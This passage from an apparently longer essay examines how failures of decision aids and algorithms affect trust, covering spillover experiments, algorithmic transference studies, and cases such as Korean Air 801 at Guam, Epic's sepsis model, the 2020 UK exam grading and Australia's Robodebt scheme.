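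Use of an aid can also decline after it is introduced. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores predicting future offending when sentencing people for felonies. The scores influenced the judges' decisions, leading to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and the researchers found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

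The judges may have come to distrust the scores, but sentencing records cannot establish this. A judge sees when someone with a low score receives a short sentence and reoffends, but rarely learns whether a person who served a long sentence would have reoffended if released earlier. This could make the scores seem less accurate than they were. Use could also have fallen because judges returned to old habits once the scores were no longer new, or because they decided that young defendants with high scores deserved leniency anyway. To find out whether trust fell along with use, researchers would need to ask judges how accurate they thought the scores were at several points after the scores were introduced.

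## Does one faulty aid lower trust in other systems?

Most workplaces have more than one decision aid. A nurse who has stopped trusting a sepsis alert may also begin to doubt the heart-rate alarm on the same screen, even if that alarm has never been wrong. This is called trust spillover, a change in trust in one system caused by the performance of another.

Spillover can happen between parts of one system, as on the nurse's screen. It can also happen between separate systems of the same kind, as when news about one state's faulty benefits software makes people expect errors from another state's. A tool's performance can also change how much people trust the person or institution using it.

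A faulty aid may also raise trust in another system. The clinicians who welcomed TREWS may have thought more highly of it because the alert it replaced was so poor.

### Several aids in one system

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) illustrates two competing predictions with a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust stops trusting the cruise control but trusts the rest of the car's automation as much as before, while a driver with system-wide trust loses confidence in the other automation too.

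Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested these predictions with 36 people on a simulated drone flight. While doing a tracking task, participants monitored two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) lists the reliability levels as 100, 85 and 75 per cent. Keller and Rice concluded that participants merged their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

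Rice and colleagues point out that their sample was small and came from one university, and that the less reliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect aid. They also dropped the second task and had the imperfect aid miss failures instead of giving false alarms. Their results were similar to those of the earlier study.

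Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). According to *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), the first aid was right 70 per cent of the time and the other seven were always right. The first aid's errors still reduced people's use of the seven perfect aids, and false alarms did so more than misses. After false alarms, people were less ready to act on the other aids' warnings and less willing to assume all was well when those aids were silent. In Sanchez's deer-warning task, by contrast, misses did more damage than false alarms to trust in the aid that made them.

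If people judged every aid by the group's average accuracy, one faulty aid should lower trust in the others less as the number of good aids grows. The table shows the accuracy people would expect from each aid if one is right 70 per cent of the time and the rest are always right.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Error in judging each perfect aid | Error in judging the faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
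| 2 | 85% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points too low | 22.5 points too high |
| 8 | 96.3% | 3.7 points too low | 26.3 points too high |

If people averaged reliability across eight aids, the faulty one would barely lower their trust in the good ones. Spillover still appeared, which suggests that either the experiment could detect small effects or people gave the faulty aid's errors extra weight. Averaging would also make people trust the faulty aid far too much. An operator who thinks of eight aids as one 96 per cent reliable system has little reason to check the one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

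### How far people tell the parts apart

Other evidence suggests that people distinguish between aids, but imperfectly. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building. Participants worked with two teammates, which they believed to be two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's reliability, which people who judged the teammates only as a single system would not do. But when one teammate was more reliable than the other, each one's reliability biased how participants judged and used the other.

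The size and even the direction of this bias depended on the kind of teammate. A poor teammate can make a good aid seem worse by association or better by comparison. Ross also found that after an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error, the reverse of algorithm aversion.

Rice and colleagues ran two studies of whether a fault in one system affects trust in others. In the first, 94 people imagined either a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the same flight without the failure. They then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens, from −3 to 3. In the second, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, and rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering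 and antilock brakes. Winter, Rice and Reid had earlier used the oxygen-mask scenario in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*.

Hearing about the failure accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in people's average trust ratings on the plane and 33 per cent in the car. These large effects overstate the evidence for spillover because the averages include the device that failed. If trust in the masks fell by four points and nothing else changed, the average of the five ratings would fall by 0.8. Rice and colleagues report that trust in the working devices also fell, but the fall differed significantly between devices, so participants did not treat the plane or the car as a single unit.

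The only measured characteristic that predicted spillover in both studies was how negatively people felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21 per cent of the variation in how much trust people lost in the plane's working devices and 18 per cent in the car's. Age, gender, education and familiarity with automation did not predict spillover, but with only about 50 to 60 people in each failure group, the studies could easily have missed modest differences.

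Professional experience may matter more. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones of the same system. This does not prove that spillover was absent, but it is reason to doubt that findings from students watching unfamiliar gauges apply to trained operators.

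People can also have good reason to judge a system as a whole. In a robot swarm, each robot moves according to what its nearest neighbours do, so a damaged robot can affect the others. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports an online study in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its robots degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it found. The participants were judging the whole swarm rather than its healthy robots, and a swarm with many damaged robots may well soon perform worse.

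### From one government algorithm to another

People have less reason to generalise between separate systems, since a fault in one state's software need not affect another's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalise more from a failed algorithm than from a failed official. Its 13 preregistered studies were mostly about government benefits and had 3,724 participants in total.

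In the first study, participants read a news article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The table shows the averages from this study and three similar ones.

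| Participants and task | Expected errors by another algorithm | Expected errors by another person | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population, social security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people in technology fields, fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers, unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

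Longoni and colleagues call the difference algorithmic transference. They propose that people see algorithms as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and think its members are much alike. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than officials are to each other (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this gap statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no difference.

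In all of these comparisons, every participant had read about a failure. If participants already expected more errors from an algorithm than from an official, part of the gap would reflect that low opinion of algorithms and not spillover. In the unemployment study, the researchers told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are inaccurate, but they did not give separate figures for algorithms and people.

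A further study with 403 people addresses this objection better. Some participants also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms, or the people making the decisions, have very little in common. With this information, the expected errors of another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, while those of another person barely changed (4.39 and 4.45), and the difference between algorithms and people was no longer significant. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the difference, it should have remained. However, the description was unusually blunt, and a government could not honestly use it for systems that do share a supplier.

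Most of the algorithms in these studies made the decision themselves, so they were not decision aids. Another experiment, with 304 people, included an algorithm that was closer to a decision aid. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, some participants judged an Ohio algorithm that would make the final decision, and others judged one that would make an initial calculation to assist a person. Ratings of expected errors averaged 5.39 for the first algorithm and 4.30 for the second. The second rating was about the same as the 4.60 that a third group gave a human official after reading about a human failure.

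Longoni and colleagues infer that people don't see a human and an algorithm working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants, who rated the chance of a wrong final decision, may have expected the algorithm to be just as faulty but the official to correct its mistakes.

### From the tool to the people who use it

People usually cannot choose whether an official or an algorithm calculates their benefits, but they can decide whether to apply. In three more studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to apply for a public service if they needed it. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure, and whose own state would use an algorithm, were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's failure and whose state would use a person. The gap was 0.52 points on a 7-point scale for disability benefits, 1.04 for assistance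 to poor families and 0.80 for consumer protection.

Spillover seems to explain only part of this reluctance. Based on the researchers' estimates, between 24 and 30 per cent of each gap came from people expecting the second algorithm to make errors too. The rest must have other causes, such as not wanting an algorithm to handle one's case even if it is accurate. For disability benefits, participants also remained fairly willing to apply after reading about the algorithm, averaging 3.15 on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely).

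An algorithm's failure at one institution may lower trust in another institution more than a person's failure does. In a study of 200 people, participants read about a failure by an algorithm or a person that a county police department used to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a different police department that used an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. Some people may object to police using an algorithm for this purpose at all, and the study had no group that read about no failure, so the failure may not explain the whole difference.

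In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a tool that works well protects trust in the person who uses it. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the student they played chose an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, or asked an AI assistant to check, which found it, or an assistant that monitored the conversation flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

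The table shows how likely participants were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| Role of the AI | No error | Error, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

Errors lowered trust in the adviser on every measure. Without AI, for example, ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness fell from 85 to 64 out of 100. The losses in the table are smaller where an AI was present, but the effect of errors did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. The experiment was too small to rule out that an AI's presence modestly reduced the loss of trust.

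Participants who had seen the AI catch an error trusted it no more than those who had not. Trust in the adviser and AI as a pair fell on two of three questions, but by less than trust in the adviser. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction gives people mixed evidence, because it shows that the pair can recover from mistakes but also that the adviser needed help.

One correction raised trust in the AI only a little, which isn't surprising. Someone who already expects an assistant to catch such errors learns almost nothing from seeing it do so, just as the ideal learner in the earlier example gains only half a point from a correct answer. The AI was also right every time, so the experiment does not show whether its mistakes would have lowered trust in the adviser, which is the spillover that a doctor who uses a faulty aid has most reason to fear.

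### When one failure is evidence about another

Generalising from one system to another is reasonable when the same cause could affect both. Suppose 20 per cent of benefits algorithms have a serious fault, and an audit finds one in Michigan's algorithm. The probability that Ohio's algorithm is also faulty then depends on what the two share. The figures below are invented.

| What the person knows about the two algorithms | Chance that Ohio's is faulty, before the audit | After the audit |
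|---|---|---|
| They share most of their code, so 80% of faults in one are also in the other | 20% | 80% |
| They have nothing relevant in common | 20% | 20% |
| There is a one-in-four chance that they share code | 20% | 35% |

The last row describes most newspaper readers, who don't know who built either system. They should become somewhat more suspicious of Ohio's. Longoni's participants were in a similar position when they read about Arkansas and judged Kentucky, so some transference was justified. They also stopped generalising when they learned that the algorithms had little in common, which suggests that they were responding sensibly to evidence. If they made a mistake, it was to assume too much similarity in the first place. Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to be much alike, since agencies either build their own or hire various contractors.

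Systems can also be linked without sharing code. Two models trained on the same records can have the same gaps, and two scanners from rival makers may have passed the same inadequate test. If one scanner fails, that is evidence against the test, which weakens the reason for trusting the other scanner. The aircraft systems in Rice and colleagues' scenario may have been linked in a similar way, through the airline's maintenance. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop by mistake might reasonably wonder how well the airline maintains the landing gear.

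The effect of one failure also depends on a person's experience of the whole category. If someone has heard of five benefits algorithms, one of them faulty, news of another faulty one raises their estimate of the share with faults from 20 to 33 per cent. Someone who knows of 100, with 20 faulty, should raise theirs only to 20.8 per cent. Most people have dealt with many officials and know that they vary, but have heard of few government algorithms, so they have some reason to learn more from one algorithm's failure than from one official's. The fighter pilots' steadier trust fits this account. The participants who worked in technology fit it less well, because they generalised about as much as everyone else, although knowing about computers is different from knowing how well benefits software has performed.

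Trusting one aid less because another has failed is harder to justify when people have watched each aid for themselves than when they have only read a news story about a failure. In the gauge experiments, a participant who has seen one gauge's aid get every case right has direct evidence about that aid, which should soon outweigh any errors by the aid on a neighbouring gauge.

The fact that two systems are both called algorithms is poor evidence that they share a fault. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about the same kind of error in unemployment benefits and attributed it to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected more errors from another algorithm (5.14) than from another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). They assumed that people had done the brand's calculations. A company whose software fails may therefore cause less distrust of its competitors if the public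 never learns that software was involved.

People may also rely on similarities that are informative about humans but not about machines, for example when they generalise from an error on an easy task. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a paper's abstract describing a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from answers that seemed less human but were no less informative.

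People can also make the opposite mistake and treat two systems as unrelated when they share the same parts. Penda Health's tool in Kenya relied on a general-purpose language model. Another company could sell a tool under its own brand that sends similar requests to the same model, and the two tools might fail on many of the same patients. Staff at a clinic that replaced one with the other after a serious error might then trust the new tool more than they should.

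## What happened when faulty systems were put into use too early?

In most experiments on trust spillover, people read about a failure or watched gauges on a screen and rated their trust the same day. Real failures can go on for years and involve managers, courts and the press. They can also have three effects that are easy to confuse: the system may do harm, people may reject it, and people may lose trust in other systems or in the institution that introduced it.

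Two aviation warnings and a hospital's sepsis score are decision aids with well-documented faults. A model that set exam grades and an Australian scheme that raised debts against people made decisions instead of advising the people who made them, so they are weaker evidence about decision aids. However, they provoked much stronger public reactions.

### Warnings about terrain

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they do not realise how close it is. In 1974, after several such accidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration required airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system, which warns the crew to pull up. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Ground proximity warnings*, the first version measured height with a radio signal aimed straight down. A crew approaching steep terrain might get 10 to 15 seconds' warning, or less.

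The early systems also gave many false alarms. According to Smithsonian Magazine, cockpit recordings from some crashes showed that the crew had deliberately ignored a timely warning. Yet the number of these accidents fell sharply after the system was introduced. The warnings therefore still helped other crews, although better training and navigation may have contributed to the fall.

Engineers then addressed the main weakness with an enhanced version that can detect terrain ahead of the aircraft, partly by using a stored map. AOPA's *Tech Talk* dates this version to the late 1990s. FlightGlobal later reported that every commercial aircraft that had flown into terrain since such systems became available had lacked one. That record is impressive, though airlines that installed the system early were probably also safer in other ways.

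The redesign did not end the false alarms. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority examined British operators' records from April 2005 to March 2006 and found seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine ones. A nuisance warning is one the system gives as designed but the crew does not need. Earlier research had found that pilots often reacted late.

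These warnings are so rare that most pilots can have little experience with them. Based on the British figures, there are about 26 per million flights, while the manufacturer, Honeywell, estimated up to 60, according to FlightGlobal. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year for 30 years would have a 27 per cent chance of ever receiving a warning at the lower rate, and 51 per cent at the higher one. Pilots' trust in the warnings therefore probably depends more on training and other pilots' stories than on their own experience.

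Pilots should respond immediately to every warning, even if only one in eight is genuine, because an unnecessary climb is far less harmful than a crash. The late reactions suggest that some pilots still doubted the redesigned system. Nearly every airliner has the system, but this is little evidence that pilots trust it, because regulators require it.

### The warning at Guam

The FAA also provided air traffic controllers with the minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts them when an aircraft on their radar is too low. At Guam, it gave many false alarms. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reports that a software change made after complaints about the false alarms left the warning useless. FlightGlobal reports instead that controllers had turned off its audible alarm. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for inhibiting the system.

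In August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of Guam's runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In its *Aircraft Accident Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other officers' failure to check it. The contributing factors it listed included the inhibited warning, poor training and the captain's fatigue. The investigators also found the Federal Aviation Administration's quality assurance for the warning system inadequate, according to the agency's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

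A working warning might not have prevented the crash, because controllers would have had to pass it to the crew and the crew would have had to act on it. But inhibiting the system removed the chance that it would. When one pilot ignores a warning, the next pilot can still receive warnings, but the change at Guam removed the true warnings along with the false ones for every flight.

The staff were complaining about a real problem, but the response was disuse by an institution. Turning off an aid is an easy way to stop its false alarms, but nobody notices the lost protection until someone needs it. The FAA could have kept more of the benefit by correcting the settings that caused the false alarms, or by suppressing warnings only where they were usually wrong.

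### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. Epic had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It regularly calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often measure such a model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, give values of 0.76 to 0.88 for a validation in Colorado. After that validation, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. In *External Validation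 of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, they reported an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figures.

The two sides had counted different things as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could react to a doctor's own suspicion of infection. Physicians at Duke thought Sepsis Watch did the same.

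The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, before the validation appeared, because nurses reported too many of them. This was three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, or 43 per cent, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent.

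The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff who have no time to respond, and treatment routines for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table gives the range across the four systems. For the second row, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

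| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

Version 2 did better at all four systems, but at least 74 per cent of the visits it flagged still did not involve sepsis. Its performance varied considerably between systems, so Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Hospitals commonly introduce such tools without this testing.

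Few hospitals seem to have rejected the model because of the 2021 results. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Some may have kept version 1 because switching takes effort, or because it seemed to work well enough for them.

Clinicians also viewed version 1 more favourably than its test results might suggest. In autumn 2023, Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and nurses at a Chicago health system that had used it for over two years. Six viewed it positively, two were neutral and two viewed it negatively. All five who dealt with it at most once a day were positive, but only one of the five who dealt with it more often was. More contact with the alerts may have made clinicians like it less, but ten interviews are too few to establish this, and nobody had asked these clinicians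 for their views before the model was introduced.

### Exam grades in 2020

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools in 2020, the UK's four governments cancelled exams and told their exam regulators to find another way to award grades. The regulators' models differed, but all combined teachers' predictions and rankings of their students with past results, including those of earlier students at the same school.

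The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* describes how exam regulators tested their grading models extensively in the short time available. They mostly examined results for large groups and found, for example, that gaps between richer and poorer students had not widened. They reviewed few individual grades before releasing them and relied on appeals to correct mistakes.

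A model can be accurate for a group overall and still give unfair results to some of its members. Suppose a student deserves a top grade in physics at a school where no one has ever received one. A model that gives enough weight to the school's past results will lower that student's grade. The effect on the national average will be too small to notice, but the student and the teacher will notice the error immediately.

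In England, the model lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. These changes were not necessarily errors, because some teachers had predicted much better results than their schools usually achieved. Without exams, nobody could know what each student would have scored, but the public could compare each grade with a teacher's prediction, and the press reported the cases where the two differed most.

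After widespread protest, all four countries reissued grades based on the teachers' assessments. The following January, England's education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". In *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, the statistics regulator was concerned that public confidence in statistical models had suffered. It also feared that other public bodies would avoid them.

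This is the closest these cases come to trust spillover, but the evidence is limited. A minister may avoid algorithms because they are unpopular, even while believing they are accurate. The regulator based its review on meetings with the exam regulators and on public documents, and did not compare surveys from before and after the results.

The regulator also identified causes of distrust other than errors. The exam bodies had not published the full method in advance, and had not fully explained how uncertain any individual grade would be. Many people believed that the models disadvantaged poorer students, although the analyses showed that gaps had not widened. The models failed to win public confidence in all four countries, so a technical choice made in only one of them cannot explain the reaction. But all four countries faced the same pandemic, and their students had the same reason to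 resent a grade for an exam they never took.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people on benefits reported with the income their employers reported to the tax office. At first this was a decision aid. A mismatch prompted an officer to review the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal an overpayment.

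From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department treated the tax data as sufficient grounds for a debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme explained that if a person did not account for the mismatch, the system spread their earnings evenly across a period that was often the whole year (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). The system then calculated what benefits they should have received each fortnight.

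Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her annual earnings of $26,000 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, which produces a debt she does not owe. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it.

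Even people who replied to the department's letter could have their earnings averaged over the period. The department asked them to confirm their total annual earnings, and many did because the total was correct. The letter included no warning that the system would then average it.

In a 2015 pilot, only about 40 per cent of the people the department wrote to made contact, so officials could have predicted that most people would face a debt based on averaging. But they did not properly evaluate the pilot, and they never tested the online screens with users. The last stage of the limited release covered about 1,000 people. In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

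By January 2017, the press was running many stories about people with wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The department had made errors harder to report by deliberately leaving the relevant phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. The government attacked its critics and insisted that it had not changed how it assessed income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government ended it in 2020, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

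The Commission described poor families who received demands at Christmas and young people driven to despair, and the press reported a suicide. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission called the removal of human involvement "a key factor in the harm".

The effect on trust is much harder to establish. In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt*, the media scholar Terry Flew argues that the scandal led to major distrust in technology, the media and essential services. According to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*, a 2023 government survey found that 63 per cent of respondents trusted Centrelink, the service that pays benefits. This was the lowest figure for any of 17 services. It fits Flew's argument, but without a comparable figure from before 2016, it isn't evidence that Robodebt lowered trust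 in Centrelink. Trust might be low anyway because Centrelink has to refuse and reduce payments even when its systems work.

Trust in Australian government also changed for other reasons while the scheme was collapsing. An Australian National University survey found that confidence in the government fell by 10.9 percentage points between October 2019 and January 2020. The Canberra Times' *Governments trust deficit could bite reform* connects the fall with severe bushfires and the prime minister's response to them. APS Reform reports that trust in public services then rose significantly during the pandemic. The timing alone is therefore not good evidence that Robodebt caused the fall or that ending it restored trust.

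National surveys could also miss a large loss of trust among the people affected. Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000, or about 2.5 per cent of Australian adults. If 62 per cent of them had trusted public services and all of those people lost that trust, the national figure would fall by only about 1.6 points. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024 2025* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people a month since July 2021. With samples of that size, researchers can't confidently distinguish a difference between two months from chance unless it exceeds about four points.

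### Harm, rejection and lost trust

The table shows the evidence for each of the three effects.

| Case | Harm | Rejection | Lower trust in other systems or the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit warnings | Crashes after crews ignored valid warnings | By some crews, not by regulators | No measurement |
| Guam warning | A lost chance to prevent a crash | By the FAA, locally | No measurement |
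| Epic model, version 1 | Heavy alert load, effect on patients unknown | One university paused alerts, many hospitals kept the model | No measurement |
| Exam grades | Distress and uncertainty for students | By the public and all four governments | Ministers avoided algorithms the next year, no survey before and after |
| Robodebt | Wrongful debts and severe distress | By critics from 2016, by the government only in 2020 | Low trust in Centrelink in 2023, no earlier comparison |

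As in the soldier task, people judged the systems by the errors they could recognise, and rejection did not depend only on how bad a system was. The exam models were soon abandoned, although the group results had passed the regulators' tests. The first Epic model was still in use at more than 100 organisations four years after a study found that it predicted sepsis poorly. One likely reason for the difference is that a disappointed student could compare the grade with a teacher's prediction, while a doctor seldom learns about a patient the model missed.

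What happens to a faulty system also depends on who has the power to stop it. Complaints from controllers at Guam and nurses in Michigan reached people who could act on them. Robodebt's recipients could not opt out, so the scheme lasted for years despite their objections.

In the two public scandals, people may also have lost trust for reasons largely unrelated to automation. Robodebt used an unlawful rule, and clerks applying it by hand would have produced the same wrong debts, only more slowly. Ministers then defended it for years. In Lee and See's terms, this gave people reason to doubt the system's purpose as well as its performance, and greater accuracy alone would not remove that doubt. Official investigations also kept attention on the conduct of individuals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal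 Commission, came out more than nine years after Robodebt's full launch.

Press coverage probably increased distrust, but unlike an unlawful policy, it is not a separate explanation. Reporters told the public about real errors that officials had missed or denied. Their stories also focused on the worst cases, so readers could learn that a system had a serious fault without learning how common it was.

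These two cases do not establish that slow correction causes lasting distrust, though it seems likely to. The exam regulators' decisions did not stand for long, yet ministers still promised to avoid algorithms the following year. Robodebt continued for three years after its faults became public, and nobody knows how much more trust Australians would have kept if the government had stopped it in January 2017. The Commission did conclude that stopping it then would have prevented enormous hardship, which is reason enough to correct faults quickly, whatever the effect on trust.

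### The case for early release

The cockpit warnings are the best argument for introducing an aid before it works well. If regulators had waited for a version that could look ahead, airlines would have flown for more than 20 years without any such warning. The early version missed some hazards and annoyed crews with false alarms, but crashes into terrain became much less common. An imperfect aid can be worth using if the alternative is worse, and delaying it also harms people, even though no one can identify who they are.

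A separate argument is that some faults appear only in use. No test of Epic's model in 2018 could have included patients with COVID-19. A test on old records also could not have shown how nurses would react to repeated alerts during an emergency, or that clinicians in Chicago would be frustrated because they could not reopen an alert after closing it.

This argument applies to fewer faults than it may seem to, because hospitals can run a model silently, calculating scores for current patients without showing them to staff. A silent trial could have revealed the first Epic model's low AUC without interrupting nurses, though it could not have measured alert fatigue because nobody would have received alerts. Early release is therefore easier to justify for learning how people respond to an aid than for learning how accurate it is.

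A small release can reveal common faults but not rare ones. The table gives the chance that a fault will occur at least once, assuming cases are independent.

| The fault affects | Chance of at least one in 1,000 cases | Chance of at least one in 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 case in 100,000 | 1% | 18% |

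Developers may have to release a system widely to find a fault that affects one case in 10,000. Robodebt's fault was far more common. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through its online stage had debts based on averaging. Officials could have discovered the problem by checking a few dozen of those debts against payslips. A trial is useful only if someone checks whether the results are accurate and is willing to delay the launch if they are bad.

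Putting a decision aid into use can also hide its faults. The 2026 study of Epic's model defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to do both for a patient who has no infection, the records may count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the model look more accurate than it was, although they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the model's introduction. Hospitals that plan to learn from early use need a way to check the aid's predictions without relying on decisions the aid may have influenced.

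Early release is easiest to justify when users can check the aid's advice and its errors do little damage before someone corrects them. Michigan's nurses could examine a patient after an alert, and the university could pause the alerts within weeks. A person with a Robodebt notice had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Students needed their 2020 grades for university places that same month, so the exam regulators could neither improve the model over several rounds nor wait for a better one. But they could have checked for extreme individual results before releasing the grades, as the statistics regulator later recommended.

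The people who bear the risk of an early release may not be those who gain from it. A company can learn from a hospital's false alarms while nurses do the extra work, and a government can save money while benefit recipients have to prove that they owe nothing. If the failure also makes people distrust other systems, competitors and other agencies are harmed too. A developer has little financial reason to consider that harm when deciding on a release date, and a regulator would find it hard to estimate because surveys from before and after past failures are lacking.

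## What restores trust, and does it restore the right amount?

When its decision aid makes an error, an organisation can improve the aid, attempt trust repair, or both. Trust repair means trying to restore people's trust directly after an error, for example by apologising or explaining what went wrong. Designers can also change how an aid presents its advice, or prepare users in advance for its errors.

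Each of these measures should raise trust in good aids but not in bad ones. A measure that raises trust in both only moves people from disuse to misuse. Suppose a user who is right in 80 of 100 cases when working alone is given either a good aid (right in 90) or a poor one (right in 60). Each case has two possible answers, and the user's errors are independent of the aid's. The table shows how the number of correct final answers depends on how often the user follows the aid when they disagree.

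| | With the good aid | With the poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| User follows either aid in 20% of disagreements | 82 | 76 |
| A measure raises this to 80% for both aids | 88 | 64 |
| A measure raises it to 80% for the good aid and cuts it to zero for the poor one | 88 | 80 |

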